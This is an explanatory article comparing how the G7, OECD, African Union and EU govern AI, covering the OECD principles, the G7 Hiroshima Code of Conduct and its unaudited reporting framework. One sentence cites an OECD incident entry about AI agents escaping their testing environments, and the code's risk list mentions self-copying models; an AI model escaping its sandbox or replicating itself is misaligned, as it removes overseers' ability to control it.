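# AI governance by the G7, OECD, African Union and European Union, and the government talks that followed the Bletchley Park summit

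## The four bodies and what each can make binding

AI governance is the laws, standards and agreements that governments use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Most of it is national. The international part comes largely from groups of states, including the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the African Union and the European Union. The OECD publishes shared principles, and the G7 has a voluntary code for AI developers. The European Union has a law with fines, while the African Union has a development strategy that its member states would have to turn into law themselves. Since November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, governments have also discussed AI at further summits and in bilateral talks, including between the United States and China.

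### Members and powers

The G7 is the loosest of the four. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each year (France in 2026, the United States in 2027), and its holder hosts the summit, pays for the year's work and decides which outsiders to invite. A joint G7 text therefore needs every leader's agreement. The 2026 summit ended without a joint communiqué for the second year running, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What does G7 do*. Leaders can still agree on single topics in such years, as they did in 2025 with a statement on AI and prosperity.

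The European Union also takes part in the G7, represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. It attends every summit but never holds the presidency because it is a bloc of 27 countries rather than a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026).

The OECD is a treaty organisation with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* gives each member one vote and requires all members to agree before the organisation acts, unless they unanimously arrange otherwise for a special case. A single government can therefore hold up a text. Countries outside the OECD may sign up to some of its texts, and the OECD counts 47 adherents to its AI principles.

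The European Union differs from both because its members have given it the power to make law. The European Commission proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt it. Ministers vote by qualified majority on most subjects, including AI, so a single government cannot block a law that enough others support. Courts and regulators then apply the law.

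The African Union has 55 member states and covers the whole continent. Heads of state and ministers make its decisions, and a commission in Addis Ababa prepares and follows up on their work. The Union can adopt strategies and draw up treaties, but its parliament only advises. Each national parliament remains responsible for legislation on AI.

All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, as do 22 of the 27 EU states (the exceptions are Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania). France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7, the OECD and the EU. No African state is a member of any of the three, and the African Union attends G7 summits as a guest when the presidency invites it, as France did in 2019. The French government endorsed the OECD's principles, the G7's code and the EU's law, so differences in national philosophy cannot fully explain why those texts differ. Much of the difference comes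 from what each body is able to adopt.

### Five kinds of instrument

Lawyers divide such rules into hard law and soft law. Hard law is binding, and an authority or court can enforce it. Soft law states what people should do but carries no legal penalty.

OECD members chose soft law for AI, although the OECD can also take "decisions", which bind every member that does not abstain. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the OECD AI Principles. The OECD describes its recommendations as "not legally binding" but as a political commitment, with an expectation that governments "will do their best" to carry them out.

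A G7 leaders' statement is weaker still, because no treaty or permanent organisation backs it. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders published the Hiroshima Code of Conduct (G7, 2023), a list of actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and called on those organisations to commit to it. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the document as "voluntary guidance", and a company that ignored the request broke no law by doing so.

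At the other extreme, an EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a goal that each state must write into its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, but its rules can still be delayed or amended. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview dates the first eight bans to February 2025, months after the law's adoption. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ninth ban from December 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

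The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, is a policy plan that sets priorities for governments. Nobody can sue a government or a company for departing from it. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that it should be read as part of a wider set of African Union texts on data and expression, which include a treaty, the Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data protection.

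After governments negotiate and adopt a treaty, it binds a state only once that state ratifies it, meaning that it formally consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone. The African Union therefore has a non-binding text that covers AI across the continent, and a binding one that covers only part of the subject and applies only to the states that have ratified it.

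### Four questions for comparing rules

The words "hard" and "soft" are too blunt for much of what follows, because a binding treaty can be too vague for anyone to break and a voluntary text can be detailed enough to audit against. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of international rules into three dimensions that vary independently. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states or other actors. Precision is the degree to which it defines unambiguously what they must do. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have been given authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

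Abbott and colleagues take their simplest example of precision from traffic rules. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" defines a breach in advance, while "Do not drive recklessly" leaves a judge to decide afterwards what counts as one. The vaguer wording can work in a legal system with judges whom drivers must obey. Most international bodies have no judges with that authority, and Abbott and colleagues point out that a vague rule there is usually interpreted by the actors it was meant to govern.

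Three of the four questions below turn these dimensions into plain terms. The question about breach is an addition to their scheme.

| Question | Dimension | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Obligation | Identified parties, without conditions | Nobody; the text disclaims legal force |
| How precisely? | Precision | Little is left to interpretation | Nobody could tell whether conduct complies |
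| Who checks? | Delegation | A court or regulator that can issue binding rulings | Only the parties themselves |
| What follows a breach? | Added | A fine, or an order to change or withdraw a product | Criticism, or nothing |

The first question is slightly wider than obligation, because with AI it matters whether a duty falls on a government or on a company. Consequence gets its own line because a company deciding whether to release a model will care a good deal whether a regulator can fine it or can only write to it. Abbott and colleagues discuss remedies and enforcement under their other headings, and they deliberately leave actual compliance out of their definition of legalisation, because including it would make it impossible to test whether legalised rules produce more compliance.

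Abbott and colleagues also rated a number of institutions. Much of the law of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, scored high on all three dimensions. The Group of 7 scored low on all three, in the same row as spheres of influence and the balance of power. Abbott and colleagues asked readers to treat the ranking as indicative, but it fits the AI instruments of two decades later rather well.

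A high score does not mean high quality. Precise rules can contain precise loopholes, and a driver who takes "drive slowly" seriously may go slower than one given a speed limit. States also have reasons to prefer softer arrangements, as Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. Such arrangements usually arise where governments disagree about the norms and guard their sovereignty, as they plainly do with AI. Governments and firms may still follow a soft rule to protect their reputation or because they expect others to reciprocate.

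Soft arrangements also sometimes harden. The agreement to protect the ozone layer began in 1985 as a binding convention with mostly general commitments, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether international rules in general are moving that way, and give examples of regimes that stayed the same or became less legalised. The ozone case does not predict how AI agreements will develop.

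### Why 2023, and what happened when

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary by the standards of 2026. The G7 prefers the term "advanced AI systems", by which it mainly means foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

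General-purpose AI models came to public attention with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They fitted existing policy badly because governments had mostly been thinking about AI with a fixed purpose, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI.

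The case for acting internationally was that a few companies in a few countries were building systems that people everywhere would use. A government could regulate sales at home, but it had little control over how a foreign company trained and tested a model, and it might worry that imposing strict rules alone would drive developers elsewhere. The G7 leaders spoke more generally of managing risks to individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values while keeping the benefits, and of closing digital divides with developing economies. They had set up the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 to promote guardrails for advanced AI globally, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023).

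The main events run as follows.

- **22 May 2019:** The OECD adopts its AI Principles.
- **30 October 2023:** G7 leaders publish the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **3 May 2024:** The OECD revises its principles to take account of generative AI and other developments.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
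- **July 2024:** The African Union adopts the Continental AI Strategy.
- **February 2025:** The first bans in the European Union's AI Act take effect.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- **25–26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce that they will set up a channel for AI incidents.

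The Hiroshima Code of Conduct appeared two days before the Bletchley summit opened, so it cannot count as a result of the summit, but the two efforts ran in parallel. G7 ministers had already reported progress on the Hiroshima Process in early September, and in their statement of 30 October the G7 leaders said they looked forward to the British summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, subscribed to that statement while EU legislators were still finishing the AI Act. *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the voluntary code as a complement to the binding law.

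China belongs to none of the four bodies, so their rules reach its government only indirectly. It discusses AI with Western states at summits, at the United Nations or one to one. Direct talks with Washington have been rare. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that after the Geneva meeting the two governments went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. The White House announced the September agreement on the 25th (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*), and China's Xinhua news agency carried the Chinese announcement a day later (*Urgent*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

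## The OECD's case: common principles and definitions

The OECD expects governments to keep writing different AI laws. A common statute was never likely, but its members could agree on a vocabulary and a set of aims. If every government means the same thing by "AI system" and wants roughly the same qualities in a trustworthy one, their laws can differ in detail and still work together. The OECD calls this interoperability. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* argues that governments need some common ground to cooperate because "AI knows no borders".

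A company might sell software for screening job applicants in France, Japan and Brazil, all of which have signed up to the principles. If the three countries defined AI differently, the law might cover the product in one but not in another, and documents written for a French regulator might be of little use to a Japanese one. With shared terms, the company can describe its system once, and the regulators can compare findings. Each government still decides what to ban and how heavily to fine, so joining limits it little, which matters in an organisation where a single member can hold up a text. The OECD also wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", which favours stating outcomes over naming techniques that may be obsolete in three years.

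An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work for the OECD's AI principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. A month after the OECD adopted the principles, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from them. This extended the ideas' reach well beyond the OECD's members, to G20 countries such as China, India and Russia. In April 2026 the OECD again made the case for compatible approaches, this time to the United Nations, ahead of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

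### What the principles ask for

Five of the OECD AI Principles are mainly for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, from its designers to an organisation that only operates it. The other five are for governments. Each principle contains several demands, and the table gives one from each.

| For whom | Principle | One of its demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI actors | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue uses that reduce inequality and protect the natural environment |
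| AI actors | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Keep humans able to oversee the system, and guard against misuse |
| AI actors | Transparency and explainability | Give people whom an output harms enough information to challenge it |
| AI actors | Robustness, security and safety | Have a way to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm |
| AI actors | Accountability | Keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable |
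| Governments | Research and development | Consider investing in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy |
| Governments | An inclusive AI ecosystem | Consider promoting data trusts, which let organisations share data safely and legally |
| Governments | Interoperable governance and policy | Consider controlled settings in which developers can test systems |
| Governments | Human capacity and the labour market | Support workers whom AI displaces, with training and social protection |
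| Governments | International cooperation | Promote global technical standards that rest on consensus |

Ministers revised the principles in May 2024, after a five-year review that the original text had required. The review, the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found the principles fit for purpose overall but recommended updates, largely because of generative AI. In its announcement, the OECD (2024) said the new text more directly addresses challenges involving privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information.

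Several additions make sense only in light of the arrival of general-purpose models. The principles now cover uses outside a system's intended purpose, including deliberate misuse. They also cover misinformation that AI amplifies, with a reminder to respect freedom of expression. The revision added the demand for a way to override or retire a misbehaving system. It also moved risk management under accountability and encourages companies to cooperate on it with their suppliers and users, since the firm that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it. The principles now explicitly mention environmental sustainability.

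A change of heading in 2024 is directly relevant to the OECD's argument. Governments had previously agreed to shape "an enabling policy environment for AI". This became an "enabling interoperable governance and policy environment" because so many countries had begun to write their own AI policies.

### The definition and its borrowers

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The word "infers" distinguishes an AI system from software such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column using a formula somebody typed in. The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", so a developer need not have written them down. The definition adds that systems vary in how autonomous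 they are and in how far they adapt after deployment.

The November 2023 revision added "content" to the list of outputs and replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to align with other international processes. It came in time for EU legislators to borrow from it.

Article 3 of the AI Act repeats the core of the OECD definition almost word for word, with the same inference from input, the same four kinds of output and the same two kinds of environment. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate second sentence, as a remark about how systems vary. But the AI Act moves them into the main definition, under which a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". EU law therefore requires some autonomy but not adaptiveness, so a model that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

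The definitions also serve different purposes. The OECD's establishes what its recommendations cover, while the AI Act's helps determine who has legal duties, which gives companies a reason to contest it in court. European judges will then interpret the Act's definition, but nobody has to follow their rulings when reading the OECD's, so identical words could gradually come to mean different things.

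Even so, this borrowing is the OECD's best evidence for its case. According to the 2024 review, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted the same updated definition. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. But a definition is probably the easiest part of a law to share. The AI Act and the convention can define an AI system the same way and still impose quite different requirements on the people who build one.

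### Follow-up without sanctions

A government joins by formally adhering to the Recommendation. The OECD's count of 47 adherents dates from May 2024 and matches the total of its 38 members, the European Union and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), which should bring the total to 48. The newspaper reported ten adherents outside the OECD, which fits if the European Union is one of them. Egypt is the only African country among the adherents.

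Once governments have adhered to the principles, the OECD relies on them seeing what other governments do. Twice a year it invites national contact points to complete a structured survey of their AI policies, including details such as budgets and target groups, and publishes the answers in an online database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It now covers more than 90 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026). An official writing a policy on AI in hiring can look up what other countries have tried. Delegates also discuss their experience in a working party on AI governance, which has to produce the next full review by May 2029.

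The OECD.AI Index makes some of this information comparable. It has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, and the OECD updates it every year. So far it covers only OECD members, which excludes Egypt, Brazil and the other non-member adherents. The OECD says the index is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. It also leaves out the five principles for AI actors, so a country could score well regardless of whether its companies follow them.

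The OECD runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects cases from reputable news media. One entry from October 2026, about AI agents that escaped their testing environments, is cited by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé in a post on the OECD's blog, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026). Because the monitor depends on the press, it will miss incidents that companies keep quiet. The OECD has also published a common format for incident reports. It says countries that adopt the format can still "tailor responses to their domestic policies and legal frameworks", and it gives them the same freedom with the definition. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for the G7.

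### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 as a separate initiative with 15 founding members, including India, Singapore and the European Union. Its main asset was a community of experts who could test and pilot ideas, supported by centres in Montreal, Paris and, later, Tokyo. The OECD hosted it from the start, and the two bodies had overlapping members and the same founding text.

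The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their AI work in July 2024 under the partnership's name. All OECD members joined, and countries outside the OECD take part as equals, which they cannot do in the OECD's own council. According to the OECD, the merged body started with 44 countries and now has 46, plus the European Union, after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Its plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme and policy outputs.

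The merger also gave governments a new reason to adhere to the principles. Under the entry conditions in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus. The OECD (2024) hoped to attract developing and emerging economies in this way. Only two countries have joined since the merger, and neither is poor. The OECD's 2024 review did not list Senegal, the only African member, or India among the adherents. Egypt adheres to the principles but does not belong to the partnership.

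### Due diligence guidance for companies

The OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Due diligence here means finding out what harm a company's business may cause and dealing with it. Petterson explains in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance links the AI principles to an older OECD text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.

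The OECD's due diligence guidance adds a procedure to the principles, which describe a trustworthy system but say little about what managers should do. *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance on Responsible AI* (Bradley, 2026) describes six steps, from writing commitments into company policy, through identifying and preventing harm, to putting right the harm that occurs. The steps apply to all businesses involved in AI, including those that only invest in it or use it. The OECD also planned an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (AusNCP, 2026). AusNCP is Australia's national contact point for the OECD's enterprise guidelines. Every government that adheres to those guidelines must have such an office, which hears complaints about companies and can offer mediation but cannot impose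 fines. The AI principles on their own provide no process for complaints or mediation.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, spent two years pressing for stronger text in the OECD's due diligence guidance on AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it calls the final version a useful resource but is disappointed that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The complaint is serious because a company that follows a sound procedure with a short list of risks in mind may never look for the others.

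### Whether the principles rule anything out

Most of the OECD's text is imprecise. Its breadth lets many governments sign it, but may also let almost any conduct satisfy it. Under three of the five principles, AI actors need only do what suits the context and the state of the art. Three of the five recommendations are for governments to "consider" something. If one developer publishes a long technical account of its model and another publishes two paragraphs, both can claim to have provided "meaningful information", and the OECD has no authority to tell either that it is wrong.

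Governments have just as much freedom in how they apply the OECD principles. The European Union adopted a law with fines, while Britain wrote cross-sector principles for its existing regulators to apply, and both adhere faithfully to the OECD's. Critics see this as evidence that the principles constrain nobody, but the OECD intended different legal traditions to work from the same ideas. The number of adherents does not show whether the resulting laws meet the real test, which is fitting together well enough for a company to reuse in one country the work it did for another.

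The OECD replies that governments carry out its standards anyway. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) attributes a high level of implementation to the evidence behind the standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. On AI, it can point to the 41 adherents that had a national AI strategy according to the 2024 review, up from only a few countries in 2017. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their strategies.

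Much of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because governments supplied the information about themselves and would probably have written AI strategies after 2017 even without the OECD. The review also found that most strategies share themes with the principles, such as inclusive growth and investment in research, but almost any AI strategy would. The cases in which a government names the OECD text as its source are better evidence of influence, but only on what governments wrote. The review described national systems for monitoring and evaluating the strategies as "still rare".

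The index cannot fill that gap while it measures only the recommendations to governments. Karamanli's committee saw a similar need in September 2026, when it adopted a draft resolution encouraging the OECD to build a country-by-country scorecard for AI at work. The scorecard would record, among other things, the share of AI systems assessed for their effects on rights and working conditions.

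## The G7's case: a voluntary code with public reporting

The OECD's principles are for anyone who works with AI. The G7 wanted more detailed instructions for the organisations that build the most advanced systems, and it wanted them quickly. Its leaders published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* just over five months after starting the Hiroshima Process. By then, European Union legislators had spent more than two years on the AI Act and were still negotiating. The G7 could move faster because it left out the issues governments tend to argue about longest, such as fines and who should impose them. In the code, the leaders ask organisations to follow the listed actions while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

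A voluntary code also lets G7 governments ask the same things of developers in Tokyo, San Francisco or Paris, despite differences in national law. No G7 government can legislate for the others, and they disagree about how much to legislate at all. The code's text allows each country to apply its actions in its own way. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package that includes the Hiroshima Code of Conduct a promising signal of international alignment.

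Public reporting is meant to give companies some of the incentive to comply that fines provide under a law. When developers publish how they test and secure their models, business customers can compare suppliers, researchers can see which precautions are common, and companies that lag behind their competitors have a reason to catch up. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued in a press release (OECD, 2025) that common reference points can also reduce regulatory fragmentation.

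Companies that sell in many countries have an interest in that. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce calls fragmentation "the real threat" in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). Business at OECD, which represents employers at the organisation, was more guarded and called the reporting system a "promising potential tool".

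### The 11 actions

On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders agreed a set of guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The principles state 11 aims in a sentence each. The code uses the same 11 sentences as headings and adds what a developer should do about each. In December 2023, G7 ministers adopted a wider package, with guiding principles for all AI actors, including organisations that only deploy or use AI. The code is still for developers, which may be universities or public bodies as well as companies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which keeps the official documents, notes that the G7 will update both October texts as the technology changes.

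The 11 actions are easier to remember by purpose than in their official order.

| Purpose | No. | What the G7 asks developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control the system | 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, before release and afterwards |
| Control the system | 2 | Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once people are using it |
| Control the system | 6 | Protect servers, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) |
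| Control the system | 11 | Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Inform others | 3 | Publish what the system can do, where it fails and what it should not be used for |
| Inform others | 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with companies, governments and researchers |
| Inform others | 5 | Adopt risk management policies and disclose them |
| Inform others | 7 | Help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks |
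| Contribute more widely | 8 | Put research on reducing risks first |
| Contribute more widely | 9 | Build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Contribute more widely | 10 | Help to write international technical standards, and use them |

The actions on control are the most specific. Under action 1, the G7 lists dangers that developers should test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation, breaches of privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

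The duty attached to this list is mild. Developers "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", but the G7 sets no minimum amount of testing and doesn't specify any result that should stop a release. It also tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but leaves developers to judge which risks are substantial.

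The G7 wants developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The provenance data under action 7 should identify the model or service that produced the content but need not identify the user. The actions on wider contributions are so loose that it is hard to imagine a developer failing them, since almost any company with a research budget could cite some work that qualifies.

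### How the reporting works

G7 leaders promised to develop monitoring tools in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and their ministers asked the OECD to design a system in the Trento Declaration of March 2024. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and opened the Hiroshima reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that committed at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 reported that year, although Amazon did so in late October, more than six months after the first deadline.

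An organisation may file if it comes from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. An Indian company such as Infosys qualifies through the partnership. Chinese developers do not, because China meets none of the three conditions.

The organisation then fills in a questionnaire. The original version had 39 questions under seven themes, with the G7's 11 actions spread across them, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that plan to report.

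| Theme | Actions covered | One thing the first version asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you classify risks? |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you train staff in your risk policies? |
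| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment | 1, 8 | What research do you pursue to reduce social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 9 | Do you support digital literacy? |

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Before the answers are published in full under the organisation's name, the OECD secretariat checks, under the OECD's rules, that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", though it may ask for further information that it does not publish. The rules give no role to outside auditors.

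An organisation that commits to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and completes the questionnaire may appear with its logo on an OECD list called the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify its compliance. The only penalty is removal from the list, which the OECD can impose on an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, knowingly gave inaccurate information, or acted inconsistently with its own report. The OECD does not look for discrepancies itself, so an accusation of false reporting would have to come from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

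The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The seven themes stayed the same. According to the OECD (2026), the new questionnaire distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description.

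The tick-boxes should make it easier to count how many organisations claim a given practice, but they also make it easier for an organisation to claim one. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeats the old rule on substance word for word, so the update added no verification.

### From the text to one company's answer

Testing before release is probably the action that matters most to outsiders. Under action 1, the G7 asks developers to test at several checkpoints, in secure environments, using both their own testers and independent ones, and to document the measures they take.

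The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* turned this into an open-ended question, asking organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit for "moving beyond the development stage". The Japanese ministry's guide suggests that a useful answer would name the methods, such as red-teaming, stress tests and checks for bias, and explain whether staff or outside evaluators carried them out.

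Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered the question in April 2025. Its entire answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is one sentence referring readers to the section on internal and external risk assessments in the Transparency Hub on its website. Anthropic answered seven of the eight questions on risk identification this way. It answered "yes" to the eighth, which asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks.

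Anthropic said in the same report that it publishes a model or system card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, with each release. Those cards can hold far more detail than a questionnaire, but the OECD's copy of the report preserves only the reference to Anthropic's page. If Anthropic later rewrites that page, readers of the report cannot see what the company was saying in April 2025 or easily compare it with what a competitor wrote.

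OpenAI filed on the same evening and gave at least one fuller answer. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about how it classifies risks by describing its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates each model's capabilities and the risk that remains after its precautions, and it requires safeguards for a model with a "High" capability score. Readers can check OpenAI's later releases against this description.

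### Who reported and what they reported

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. For version 2.0, the OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Nine of the 31 came from France, up from none in 2025. France hosted the launch, so a host government's encouragement may do much to increase participation. No organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, reported in either round.

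Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined in 2026. Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models, reported in neither. When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among them, but none of the three had a report on the OECD's 2026 list by late November. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

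Many of the other participants do not develop frontier AI. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, which has reported twice. The OECD wanted this breadth, and version 2.0 was meant to attract smaller firms in particular. The mix affects the statistics, because a school counts as much as OpenAI.

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered 20 reports. The other five from that year came after it was published. The OECD found that tools for tracing the origin of content, such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures, were still limited beyond some large firms. Japan's guide draws on the same analysis and describes risk management that looks fairly similar across companies. Many organisations assess risks at several stages, from design to use, and test their systems with simulated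 attacks. Some release a system to gradually larger groups of users. Many bring in outside experts, but some do not.

OECD staff have begun to publish findings from the second round on the organisation's blog. *Inside AI risk management* introduced the 31 reports, submitted between June and September 2026. A follow-up on 1 December, *Governing agentic AI*, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle.

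Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system around an agent, including its tools, data, memory and connections. An agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's payment system. One of the eight, a micro-enterprise (a firm with fewer than ten employees), asks of each tool "what it could do without human action". The other 18 may do similar work without having mentioned it. Still, asking everyone the same questions can expose this kind of gap without a government having to pass a law.

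### Whether unaudited answers are worth having

The companies decide whether to report and how much to reveal, and nobody audits their reports. Public reporting therefore puts little pressure on careless developers, which can decline to take part, or on participants, which can describe only their best practices.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review of 24 first-round reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people involved. It found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked. Many said they had a policy on privacy without explaining what was in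 it.

Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something rather than exactly what it did. They also found that larger firms relied heavily on links to their own documents, while smaller ones more often answered within the report. The reporting framework may therefore reveal the least new information about the developers whose systems carry the greatest risks.

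Defenders can reply that the OECD never intended an audit, and that a stricter system would have fewer participants. Some evidence supports this. Researchers who interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. Bogen and colleagues themselves warn that demands for too much detail could put off smaller companies. They also found that reporting helped participants clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together, benefits a company can gain even if no outsider reads its report.

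But the G7's argument depends on outsiders reading the reports and telling good practice from bad. About half of the survey's respondents, who came from the AI community, knew of the reporting framework but not in detail. An ordinary business customer probably knows less. According to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, participants suggested more structured guidance because the reports were sometimes hard to compare. The resistance to scoring is also a problem for the G7, because a company with better practices than its competitors gains little if nobody can point out the difference.

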